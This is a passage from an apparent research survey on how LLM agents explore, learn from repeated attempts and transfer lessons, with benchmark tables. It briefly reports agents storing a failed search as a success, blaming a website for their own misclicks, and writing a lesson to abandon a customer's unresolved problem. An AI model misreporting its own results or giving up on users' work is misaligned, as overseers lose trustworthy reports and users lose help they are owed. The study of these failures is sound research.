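### Missing knowledge and missed evidence

An agent can make the same mistake because it lacks knowledge or because it explores badly. Giving it the missing information, as Singh and colleagues did with their notes, helps to distinguish these causes. *DiG-bench* does this for whole games by comparing play with and without the rules.

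When Engländer and colleagues put the solution in the task prompt, gpt-oss-120b's success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 44.5% to 76.3%. In a much smaller intervention, they sent the agent a message when it first saw the planted file, asking it to consider whether anything it had observed might be relevant. The share of runs in which it used the file rose from 37% to 53%, although the message contained no new facts about the task.

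Exploration can therefore fail because the agent never takes the action that would reveal a fact it needs, or because the fact appears and the agent doesn't act on it. More searching helps only in the first case. The café agent that ordered 120 eggs may never have asked about the kitchen. If it had already received a list of the kitchen's equipment, a prompt to reread the list would probably have helped more than another question.

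### What exploring costs

An agent can learn a lot by brute force if it is allowed enough actions. In a preview competition for ARC-AGI-3 in 2025, the rules allowed up to 96,000 steps per game, according to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025). The two best entries searched through many possible actions to find a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%. Under the current limit, an agent gets about 250 actions on a level that takes a person 50, which makes this kind of search far less useful.

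The scoring also makes it better to explore in early levels than in later ones. Suppose a game has five levels that each take a person ten actions. Taking ten extra actions on the first level would lower an otherwise perfect agent's score for the game by 5 percentage points, while taking them on the last level would lower it by 25.

Astra needed less experience of each game than a person did, but the score does not include the cost of computation. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before small bonuses for success.

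Outside a game, a simple rule gives a first estimate of whether a check is worthwhile. Let $q$ be the chance that an assumption is false, $L$ the loss from acting on it, $c$ the cost of checking and $u$ the chance that the agent acts correctly on what the check reveals. Checking pays on average when

$$u\,q\,L > c$$

If a bad order would waste $40 and there is a 10% chance that the kitchen has no stove, an agent that always acts on what it learns should pay up to $4 to check. An agent that acts on it only half the time should pay up to $2. Asking the staff costs almost nothing, so both should ask. But an agent must make its own estimate of $q$, the chance that the stove is missing, and in an unfamiliar place it may not realise that there is anything to doubt.

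Checking is not worth doing when the only way to learn is to take the full risk. An agent can't undo a signed lease or restart an opening weekend, and it may not have the right to experiment with other people's money or data. It can sometimes ask someone who knows, or try a smaller version first, such as ordering six eggs before 120. If neither is possible, the agent should leave the decision to a person or not make the attempt.

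## Learning from repeated attempts in the same environment

When little is lost by failing, an agent can treat a failed attempt as exploration. How quickly failures become rarer depends on how often the agent meets each friction and whether it learns from the encounter. A simple model with invented numbers shows why progress tends to be fast at first and slow later.

Suppose that friction $i$ arises in any one attempt with probability $q_i$ and ruins the attempt unless the agent has already learned to deal with it. Each time the agent meets the friction, it learns to deal with it with probability $f$. After $k$ attempts, the chance that it still hasn't learned is $(1-fq_i)^k$. If the frictions are independent, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

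$$P_{k+1} = \prod_i \left[1-q_i\,(1-f q_i)^k\right]$$

A hypothetical shop has three common frictions that each arise in half of all attempts, and twenty rare ones that each arise in 2%.

| Attempts already made | Learns every time ($f=1$) | Learns half the time ($f=0.5$) | Learns every time, except that it never learns one common friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 28% | 16% | 19% |
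| 2 | 45% | 25% | 26% |
| 5 | 66% | 47% | 34% |
| 20 | 76% | 72% | 38% |
| 100 | 95% | 86% | 47% |

The common frictions cause most of the early failures, and a good learner gets rid of them within about five attempts. The rare ones last longer because each turns up only once in fifty attempts on average, and an agent can't learn from an obstacle it hasn't met. If the agent learns half as reliably, its success rate is almost 20 percentage points lower after five attempts but only about 5 points lower after twenty.

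The last column shows how uneven capabilities can limit an agent's success rate. If an agent keeps blaming the website for its own misclicks, as Gemini did, and the problem arises in half of all attempts, its success rate can never exceed 50%, however well it handles everything else.

The model is optimistic in assuming that the agent meets every friction that arises, even after another has ruined the attempt. Real attempts often stop at the first friction, before the agent meets the rest. If three frictions were always present and each one stopped the agent, it would need three failed attempts to discover them all.

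In the 1960s James Duane of General Electric found a similar curve for machines. As engineers tested and repaired new equipment, its cumulative failure rate fell roughly as a power of total operating time, quickly at first and then more slowly.

### Twenty games with hidden rules

To measure how fast real agents learn, researchers need an environment that the agents can't already know. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains twenty text games whose rules are new and sometimes run against common sense. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard does not.

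The player receives a goal, a description of the situation and a list of valid actions. It chooses an action, reads what happened and continues until the episode ends with a score. Unlike in ARC-AGI-3, the player knows its goal from the start and doesn't need to interpret images. It can't read the game's source code.

Fifteen of the games last five episodes, and five harder ones last ten. Each agent plays through every game three times and carries nothing over from one trial to the next. In half of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the underlying rule stays the same.

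Scores are percentages of a reference score, which is the exact maximum for 14 of the games and a partial or estimated one for the rest. Each harder game has three times the weight of a normal one. If $y_t$ is the average score in episode $t$ and a game lasts for $T$ episodes, the four measures are:

- **Peak:** the best score in each trial, averaged over the three trials.
- **Average:** the mean of $y_t$ over all episodes.
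- **Gain:** the average score in the last $k$ episodes minus that in the first $k$, where $k$ is 2 for the shorter games and 3 for the longer ones.
- **Slope:** the number of points per episode by which a straight line through the scores rises.

Gain understates very fast learning. An agent that scored 0 in the first of five episodes and 100 in the other four would have a gain of only 50, because the second episode counts as early.

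### How much eleven models improved

All eleven models played in OpenCode, an open-source harness for coding agents that lets a model use files and run programs.

| Model | Peak | Average | Gain | Slope | Early episodes (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 | +5.22 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 | +5.88 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 | +5.13 | 43 |
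| Qwen 3.8 Max | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 | +6.30 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.0 | 52.2 | +19.8 | +5.37 | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 68.5 | 50.2 | +17.1 | +4.24 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58.3 | 39.9 | +10.7 | +2.47 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 | +3.71 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.9 | 35.6 | +15.7 | +3.72 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.2 | 38.2 | +14.7 | +3.66 | 31 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 | +1.83 | 18 |

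The last column shows an estimate of the average score over the first two or three episodes, calculated by subtracting half the gain from the average across all episodes. The estimate is correct if scores in the middle episodes fall halfway between the early and late ones. If scores rise quickly and then level off, the true figures are somewhat lower.

On this estimate, even the best model earned only about half of the available points in its early episodes. It earned a little over 70% in its last two or three. Every model improved, but the weakest gained less than half as many points as the leaders, although it had much more room to improve.

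Li and colleagues observe that Qwen 3.8 Max improves most, although Opus 5.5 has the highest scores. But the two models' gains differ by only 2.2 points, and each varied by about 4 points from trial to trial. With three trials each, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Learning speed also depends on the game. In Dungeon, the player searches twenty rooms for treasure and a way out. A straight line fitted to Kimi K3's scores rises from about 45 in the first episode to 97 in the fifth. In Catnip, the player has to discover which actions suit each of six targets and when to leave, and Kimi K3's fitted line rises only from about 29 to 53 over ten episodes.

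The records of play suggest why weaker models learn less. In Poisoner, the player serves dishes to a king and works out his tastes from what he accepts. In one trial, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of the five episodes, even though the king had rejected some of those dishes. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then served a dish that helped it rule out temperature too. In terms of the simple model, both met the same friction, but GPT-5 Mini's $f$ was close to zero.

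An agent can also learn a rule and fail to use it well. In Haunted Inn, Opus 5 knew which guests could not sleep in which rooms, but it gave each guest any room that was safe at that moment and had no safe room left for the last guest. This is the greedy planning that Wang and colleagues described. In the next episode, Opus 5 kept some rooms in reserve, so it had used experience to correct its planning as well as its knowledge of the rules.

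### What agents achieve without memory

A rising score is evidence of learning only if it would not have risen anyway. As a control, Li and colleagues had three of the models play in a simpler harness that erased everything between episodes. They also tested five ways of carrying experience forward. The table gives each model's average score, with its gain in brackets.

| Method | What the agent carries forward | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5 Mini |
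|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing | 31.9 (+0.3) | 36.6 (−5.1) | 30.5 (−0.1) |
| Full records | Every action and result | 48.0 (+16.9) | 48.2 (+11.4) | 37.3 (+5.9) |
| Reflexion | Lessons written after each episode | 40.4 (+14.8) | 48.8 (+11.6) | 34.4 (+3.6) |
| ReasoningBank | A few general lessons per episode | 40.1 (+8.3) | 45.3 (+12.3) | 32.5 (−0.4) |
| EvoTest | A revised prompt and a program that tracks the game's state | 48.0 (+1.8) | 51.3 (+9.4) | 31.8 (+7.4) |
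| Agent Workflow Memory | Step-by-step routines from successful episodes | 37.0 (+4.8) | 37.8 (+0.7) | 28.9 (−2.9) |

For an agent without memory, every episode is a first attempt. The first row is therefore the best available estimate of how well these models do on first attempts, about a third of the reference score. An agent without memory should also have a gain of zero. Opus 5's gain of −5.1 may be due to chance, or later versions of the changing games may have been harder. Full records raised the gain over the control by about 16.5 points for both Kimi K3 and Opus 5, and by 6 points for GPT-5 Mini.

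The control also shows that peak scores can mislead. Without memory, Opus 5 averaged 36.6, but its best episode in each trial averaged 53.4. With full records, its peak was 60.9. More than two-thirds of the gap between an ordinary first attempt and the peak with memory could therefore come from one of several tries happening to go well. An agent's success on its fifth attempt isn't enough to show that it has learned anything.

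### Full records or distilled lessons

With Kimi K3, keeping full records matched or beat the other methods on all four measures, even though most of what happens in a game is irrelevant to the next one. Li and colleagues explain that a summary can turn a partial understanding into a firm rule, while a full record keeps the evidence that would let the agent reconsider.

Their example comes from GemForge, where players combine materials into gems and then combine gems into more valuable ones. In one trial, Opus 5 with EvoTest tried to combine jade and opal and got worthless slag. Its revised prompt later included a rule never to combine gems at that level or the next, which ruled out pairs it had never tried, including one that would have worked. It scored 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83 points out of a possible 791. The simple model leaves this out, because its agents can fail to learn from a friction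 but can't learn something false.

The example shows how a distilled rule can do harm, but GemForge as a whole is poor evidence for keeping full records. With Kimi K3, EvoTest reached an average peak of 81.8% in this game, compared with 28.6% for full records. An agent that keeps its full history can also draw a false conclusion from it. After one failed combination, Opus 5 in OpenCode decided to "never combine tier-3 gems" and kept repeating a plan worth 426 points.

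Across all the games, the advantage of full records depended on the model. With Opus 5, EvoTest had the highest average and peak, and ReasoningBank had the largest gain. Averaged over the three models, full records had the highest average score, gain and slope, while Reflexion had the highest peak. Agent Workflow Memory did little better than no memory. It does not use failed episodes, which may be a serious handicap in an unfamiliar environment, where most early episodes are failures.

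Full records also have practical limits. With Opus 5 they cost an estimated $3.09 per episode, compared with $0.79 for Reflexion, which had a slightly higher average score. They grow with every attempt, and once they no longer fit into the model's input, the harness drops the oldest episodes. Five episodes of a text game may fit, but several months of running a shop probably would not, so an agent running a shop needs summaries, such as the attendance policy that Luna wrote. A full record also contains the agent's own mistakes. In Sinha and colleagues' dictionary task, earlier mistakes in the input led models that did not reason before answering to make more.

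Evidence from more ordinary work is mixed. In *PATH-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash long sequences of tasks. When most of the earlier tasks were useful preparation, the model averaged 70.2% on programming tasks without memory, 70.0% when it retrieved the most similar past records, and 73.9% with AutoSkill, which distils experience into reusable skills. On tasks that used tools over several turns, retrieving past records worked best, at 45.5%, compared with 42.4% for AutoSkill and 42.8% without memory.

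*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) offers some support for distillation. Written procedures for workplace tasks, such as making spreadsheets, raised the share of tasks that agents fully completed by 2.8 percentage points, and revising the procedures once added another 5.2. *S3Gym*, another benchmark that uses text games, also links successful self-improvement to the structure of the task and how the agent represents its experience.

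As a compromise, Li and colleagues suggest linking each rule to the events behind it. An agent could then read the short rule most of the time and return to the evidence when something unexpected happened. In GemForge, the link would have shown that a ban on many combinations was based on a single failure.

### How much the harness changes

Both Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also played in the harnesses that their own developers make.

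| Model and harness | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | +14.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | +22.2 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's peak was 17.3 points higher in Codex than in OpenCode, which put it level with Opus 5's peak in OpenCode. The ranking of the eleven models therefore partly reflects how well each works with OpenCode. A developer's own harness doesn't necessarily cost much more to use. Opus 5 cost an estimated $0.65 per episode in Claude Code and $2.57 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol cost $0.14 in Codex and $0.12 in OpenCode.

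Li and colleagues attribute these gains to models being trained in their developers' harnesses and to harnesses being adapted to the models. They didn't test this directly, and the harnesses differ in many other ways.

A flexible harness seems to suit strong models better than weak ones. Opus 5 and Kimi K3 did better in OpenCode than with any of the memory methods in the simpler harness, perhaps because OpenCode let them decide when to look back at earlier episodes or check a plan with a program. In the game Model Auditor, where the player predicts a machine's outputs, Opus 5 wrote programs to work out the hidden rule and scored 100 in the last two episodes. GPT-5 Mini, by contrast, peaked at only 34.0 in OpenCode, where it could use its earlier episodes, compared with 48.7 in the simpler harness with no memory.

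### People and agents on the same games

Between 21 and 30 college students also tried each game, without AI tools or code. They were paid to take part, and the highest scorers received a bonus.

| Players | Peak | Average | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Best three students in each game | 79.1 | 50.1 | +18.9 |
| All eligible students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
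| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |

The human score in the first row is slightly higher, but Li and colleagues based it on whichever student reached the highest peak in each game. It may therefore combine results from as many as twenty people, each chosen partly for having been lucky. The agent's score is an average over three trials. Ten of the eleven models in OpenCode had a higher peak than the average student. Overall, the best of about 25 students usually beat a typical run of a leading agent, while a typical student did much worse.

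In games that stayed the same between episodes, the top three students varied their actions more from one episode to the next than the agents did. Li and colleagues compared the order of actions in each pair of consecutive episodes, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The students averaged 0.54 and the agents 0.66. After an episode that went worse than the one before, the students set a new personal best in the next episode 33% of the time (13 of 39 cases), compared with 22% for the agents (52 of 238). Li and colleagues suggest that people try more varied strategies, while agents stick with one that partly works.

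That may be right, and the GemForge run that stopped at 426 points fits it, but the figures don't establish it. The agents compared were the six versions of Opus 5 in the simpler harness. One of them had no memory, so it could repeat itself with no record of having done so. The students were chosen because they had reached high peaks, and people chosen that way tend to have more personal bests. Even without these problems, a gap as large as the one between 33% and 22% would arise by chance about one time in nine in samples of this size.

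The students and Opus 5.5 also seem to have different strengths. The best students beat Opus 5.5 in GemForge, which rewards trying new combinations. Opus 5.5 did better in Model Auditor and in RedEye, where the player combines clues and then carries out a rescue in the right order. Persistence may explain part of the difference. In Model Auditor, the two best students each tested the machine 57 times over the first two episodes, but over the last three, one tested it only 18 times and the other not at all.

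### Learning over longer tasks and without a score

Games that take a few minutes might exaggerate how well agents learn, because everything that matters still fits into the model's input. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses an obscure board game that takes an experienced person two to four hours to play through. The game has 21 objectives, which the agent must discover. The agent plays ten times, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. Because the harness repeatedly compresses the conversation, the agent has to keep notes to retain specific facts.

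The control is stronger than the one in the text games because the same agent plays in the same harness, but it gets only two playthroughs and must score as highly as it can from the start. When an outside organisation audited the test in July 2026, practice either made no clear difference or lowered the score. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models achieved two or three more.

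Epoch AI attributes the earlier failures to poor notes. The auditors found that agents left contradictions in their notes and filled them with irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI dropped its runs of 18 playthroughs because the extra practice made little difference. These results support the view that leading agents now learn from repeated attempts, but that until recently they learned much less when they had to decide for themselves what to write down.

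Both tests let the agent return to the same game and find out how well it was doing. *AgentStream* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) removed both advantages. Its agents worked through 50 different tasks from each of six benchmarks, including software repair and customer service, and had to judge their own work because nobody told them which answers were correct. Five methods of storing experience raised the success rate by an average of only 1.4 percentage points when the agent stayed within one benchmark.

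| Model | Average without stored experience | Average change within one benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8% | −0.35 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6% | +2.71 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9% | +1.75 points |

Yan and colleagues argue that a model must already be fairly capable to benefit, because a weak one mostly stores failures it can't learn from. Three models are too few to establish this, and GPT-5.4's average is low partly because it scored 2% on a set of expert exam questions where Gemini scored 52%. The 2% score may reflect a problem with the set-up as much as a lack of ability. The models are also older than those at the top of the game rankings.

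Still, the contrast with the games is large, probably partly because these tasks were familiar kinds of work, so the agents had fewer hidden rules to discover. The lack of a score is another likely cause. In the simple model, the agent always knows when a friction has ruined an attempt, but without a score, an agent can wrongly believe it has succeeded and store the mistake as a method that works.

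## Whether lessons carry over to a different environment

An agent that orders 120 eggs for a café without a stove can learn the narrow lesson that this café has no stove, or the broad lesson to find out what equipment a kitchen has before ordering food for it. Either lesson prevents a second bad order in the same café, but only the broad one makes the agent's first week in another café safer. An observer who watches only the first café can't tell which lesson the agent has learned.

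Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, found that lessons from failed attempts sometimes let agents complete the tasks they had failed, but rarely helped with other tasks. They call this difference the repair–generalisation gap.

### Learning from failure alone

The agents began with no stored experience and could learn only from failed attempts. Let $S_t$ be what an agent has stored after task $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of its attempt, $y_t$ the result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $U$ the method that turns records into lessons. Then

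$$S_t = \begin{cases} S_{t-1} & \text{if } y_t = 1 \\ U(S_{t-1}, \tau_t) & \text{if } y_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

The model never changes. A separate program checked the results and held back the successful runs, but it gave the agent no feedback, so the agent had to work out for itself whether anything had gone wrong.

Zhao and colleagues compared three ways to store lessons. ReasoningBank, which Li and colleagues also tried on their text games, adds general lessons to a memory. SkillOpt edits a document of instructions and keeps an edit only if it raises the score on separate validation tasks. Evo-Harness sorts lessons into general strategies and guides for particular kinds of task, and the harness gives the agent the relevant ones before it starts.

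Seven of the ten models came from the open Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families and had 4 to 35 billion parameters. The other three were DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked in four environments: the simulated home ALFWorld, the online store WebShop, the websites of WebArena-Verified, and τ²-Bench-Verified, where an agent serves customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Each model learned from tasks it had failed in all three attempts.

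The researchers measured repair by letting the agent retry the failed tasks once after each update. They measured transfer by giving it a fixed set of other tasks from the same environment. This is a mild test of transfer because the requests were new but the website and tools were the same.

Most configurations on the four websites still finished at or below their starting score. The table gives examples from one website and from WebShop, where a partly correct purchase earns partial credit.

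| Model and method | Environment | Other tasks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, ReasoningBank | Reddit-style forum | 25.9% → 7.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, ReasoningBank | Reddit-style forum | 55.6% → 48.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Evo-Harness | WebShop | 31.1% → 23.8% |
| GLM-5.1, SkillOpt | WebShop | 27.4% → 27.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SkillOpt | WebShop | 21.6% → 32.2% |

The last row is an exception. SkillOpt may do better because its validation step throws out edits that don't help. That step uses true scores, though, so SkillOpt gets some outside guidance even if the agent never sees it.

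Retries on the websites also had modest success. Between 3.5% and 15.4% of them succeeded, and some of those may have been luck. An agent with a 10% chance of completing a task on each try will fail four times in a row about 66% of the time, and it still has a 10% chance on the fifth try even if it has learned nothing.

Two features of the design make the gap look clearer than it is. The repair rate starts at zero and can only rise, whereas the score on other tasks starts higher and can fall. The forum had only 27 other tasks, so the larger Qwen model's decline there amounts to two tasks. The result is more convincing across many configurations than in any single one. More experience didn't change the result in ALFWorld, where three of the models worked through 800 failed tasks without a sustained improvement on new ones.

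### False lessons and narrow ones

Three paid annotators compared the stored lessons with the runs they came from and found four kinds of error. Each percentage is the share of Evo-Harness updates in ALFWorld that contained that error, and one update could contain several.

| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crediting a step that contributed to the failure | Recording a search that used up all the available steps as a good method | 29.9% | 21.2% |
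| Blaming the wrong cause | Treating filters on the wrong page as proof of having found the right category | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Dropping a condition | Turning "go back before a new search" into a rule to go back from every results page | 31.5% | 25.7% |
| Storing a harmful instruction | Giving up on a customer's problem after three failed explanations, although repairs remain | 36.2% | 23.9% |

In one ALFWorld task, an agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It checked all ten drawers, found the statue on the first shelf, left it there and kept searching until it ran out of steps. It then stored the search as a success and advised future agents to finish one type of container before starting another.

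The set-up probably encouraged mistakes like this, because nobody had told the agent that it had failed. The café agent was in a better position, since the staff could tell it that the eggs were useless.

Correct lessons can also fail to carry over. Zhao and colleagues tested a version in which people removed every lesson they couldn't verify. Repair improved modestly in all five configurations, but in four of them the final score on other tasks was no better than with no stored lessons. The remaining lessons were correct but tied to the steps and conditions of the task that produced them, such as the fact that one café has no stove.

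### Why successes transfer better

The researchers then gave Qwen3.5-27B the advantages they had withheld. It could learn from successful runs, see the official verdict on its failures, or return to a failed task for up to 20 more turns to find out what had gone wrong.

Successful runs helped most, giving the highest final scores on all four websites and, with SkillOpt, on WebShop. The official verdicts helped less, even though in the customer-service tasks they could include the exact action the agent should have taken. Extra investigation also brought limited gains, which changed little whether the agent had 5, 10 or 20 turns.

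A success may teach an agent more than a failure does. If an agent can think of twenty ways to do a task and only one works, a failure rules out one of them, while a success identifies the one that works. A successful run also shows how the steps fit together, which a list of mistakes does not.

The comparison has a weakness, because the successful runs came from tasks that the model had completed in all three attempts. Those tasks were easier and may have resembled the test tasks that the model could complete. Using successful and failed runs of the same tasks would separate the effect of success from the effect of easier tasks.

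In Learn2Play, Agent Workflow Memory, the method that stored only successes, did little better than no memory, but it had few early successes to store. Zhao and colleagues provided a steady supply of successes, which an agent in a new environment can't expect.

### When the rule stays and the surface changes

Li and colleagues tested transfer more directly in the ten games they reshuffle between episodes. In Poisoner, for example, the menu changes but the king's tastes stay the same. As a control, they had agents play the same games for ten episodes without reshuffling. The table gives the average increase in score per episode, in points.

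| Model and harness | Same every time | Re-shuffled | Share of slope kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 | 46% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, OpenCode | 4.50 | 2.76 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 4.49 | 2.34 | 52% |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 | 48% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 3.16 | 3.57 | 113% |
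| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 4.30 | 3.77 | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 | 108% |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when it repeated the same game, but it was among the slowest to improve when the game's surface features changed. Someone who had seen only its progress on the repeated game would have greatly overestimated how well it would do in the next one.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that an agent can remember what worked without knowing why. Suppose a menu has five dishes and the king will eat only one. An agent that remembers the dish's position will always be right if the menu stays the same, but will be right only one time in five if the dishes are shuffled. An agent that has worked out what the king likes will be right in both cases.

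Both kinds of agent appear in the records. GPT-5 Mini kept serving the king the first dish on the menu and had written this habit into its notes as a policy. Opus 5 compared the dishes the king had accepted and rejected, inferred a condition with five features, and repeatedly scored 100 on new menus. In SynergyCorp, the office game where the player seeks promotion, Opus 5 had learned which visible features of a boss's desk went with which preferences. It applied what it had learned to new bosses, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash spent some of their 30 actions testing each new boss from scratch.

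Small differences in the table mean little because each figure is based on only three trials per game. In a simpler harness, Opus 5 without any memory had a slope of about −0.5 in the unchanged games instead of the expected zero. Chance could therefore explain most of Opus 5's drop of 0.59 in OpenCode, but it is unlikely to explain Sonnet 5's drop of 2.67.

A slope also measures improvement, not the level reached. GPT-5.6 Sol's slope fell by half in OpenCode but not at all in Codex. Codex may help the model transfer what it learns, or the model may have scored higher from the start in Codex and had less left to gain.

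### Training on altered environments

Training might teach an agent to check its assumptions wherever it works, because training changes the model itself. Stored lessons don't change the model, and a note about a particular café can't teach that general habit.

Singh and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They mostly used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each task several times and training makes the actions from its better attempts more likely. One version trained on 8,000 ordinary terminal tasks. Another trained on 4,000 ordinary tasks and 4,000 in which AGNI had made an assumption false. In a paired version, the altered tasks were modified copies of the ordinary ones, so the model trained on both forms of each task.

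All the test tasks were new to the models. The last column divides the score on changed tasks by the score on original ones.

| Training | Original tasks | Changed tasks | Adaptation gap | Changed ÷ original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 points | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, GRPO | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 points | 20% |
| Ordinary tasks, ECHO (another method) | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 points | 38% |
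| Half altered, GRPO | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 points | 49% |
| Half altered and paired, GRPO | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 points | 49% |

Ordinary GRPO training widened the gap between the model's scores on the original and changed tasks from 29.2 to 45.8 points, but it did not make the model worse at adapting. Both scores rose, and the gap grew because the score on the changed tasks stayed at about a fifth of the score on the originals. Training in altered environments raised that proportion from a fifth to a half, with almost no loss on the original tasks.

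The model improved further when Singh and colleagues had it label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. After training on paired tasks with these labels, it solved 37.9% of the changed tasks. Rewarding particular labels added less than a percentage point at best, and one such reward lowered the score to 25.1%.

AGNI made the changes for both training and testing, so the model may have adapted to the kind of obstacle AGNI creates. On tasks from another collection, TB-Lite, which AGNI had also changed, training on altered environments raised success only from 2.7% to 4.1%, or to 5.0% with pairs. The improvement is evidence of transfer, but an agent with such a low success rate would be of little use in a new environment.

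### Exploration collapse

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent's attempts too similar. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared the share of tasks a model solves in one attempt (pass@1) with the share it solves at least once in eight attempts (pass@8). In unfamiliar environments, training often raised pass@1 a little while pass@8 fell, a pattern they call exploration collapse. The model gets better at one route and stops finding the others, so retrying helps less than before training.

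The test environments included Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses a grid while avoiding holes. The table gives pass@1 and pass@8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% / 47.3% | 17.2% / 49.2% | 1.6% / 11.3% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6% / 34.0% | 22.1% / 30.7% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
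| The same, with positions spelled out | 52.7% / 53.9% | 27.6% / 34.8% | 39.1% / 72.3% |
| SPA | 59.8% / 69.5% | 70.9% / 75.0% | 59.6% / 94.9% |

Seven extra attempts raised the share of solved Sokoban puzzles by 31 points before training on Sokoban, and by 8 points after ordinary training. Pass@8, the share of tasks solved in at least one of eight attempts, fell for all four small models in FrozenLake but rose for two of them in Sokoban. In ALFWorld and WebShop, which resemble text the models had seen before, pass@1 and pass@8 both rose.

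Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to models' poor understanding of their input. The model receives a Sokoban board as rows of symbols, which it predicts very poorly. Its perplexity, a measure that rises as a model's predictions of a text get worse, was 164 on these boards, while guessing at random among the seven possible symbols would give 7. Adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets lowered the perplexity to about 20.

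Their remedy, SPA (short for Self-Experience Agent), adds a stage before reinforcement learning:

1. The model plays the game and, before each move, describes the current state and predicts the next one.
2. The researchers replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator.
3. They train the model on these corrected records, so that it learns how its actions change the environment.
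4. Ordinary reinforcement learning follows, with the coordinates included.

The coordinates alone produced most of the gain in pass@1 on Sokoban, while most of the gain on FrozenLake came from learning to predict what actions do.

SPA depends heavily on the true states. When the researchers left the model's own descriptions uncorrected, pass@1 on Sokoban fell to 39.2%, below the score with coordinates and no extra stage. Developers can get true states from a simulator but not from a new shop, so SPA is easiest to use where they already have an exact model of the environment.

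SPA's benefits also mostly failed to carry over to other environments. After training on Sokoban, a model solved 15.9% of FrozenLake puzzles in one attempt, compared with 17.2% for an untrained model. On larger Sokoban boards with two boxes, it did better than the baseline but solved only 0.9% of puzzles.

### From one environment to another

In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured transfer by training each model in one of five environments and testing it in all five. In SearchQA, the agent answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft, it crafts items using recipes from Minecraft, and in BabyAI, it follows instructions in a small grid world. The table shows the scores of Qwen2.5-7B, with training environments in rows and test environments in columns.

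| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | **86.5** | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | **46.1** | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | **80.9** | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | **92.0** | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | **88.8** |

Training raised the score by an average of 41 points in the training environment and 3.4 points in the others. For the 3-billion-parameter version of the model, the gains were 51 and 3.3 points.

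The average effect is small, but some individual effects are large, in both directions. Training in SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18 points. The untrained model tended to paste a customer's whole request into the search bar, while the trained one had learned to search for the key details. Training in BabyAI, however, cut the WebShop score by almost two-thirds. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model came to depend on this list, which WebShop doesn't provide.

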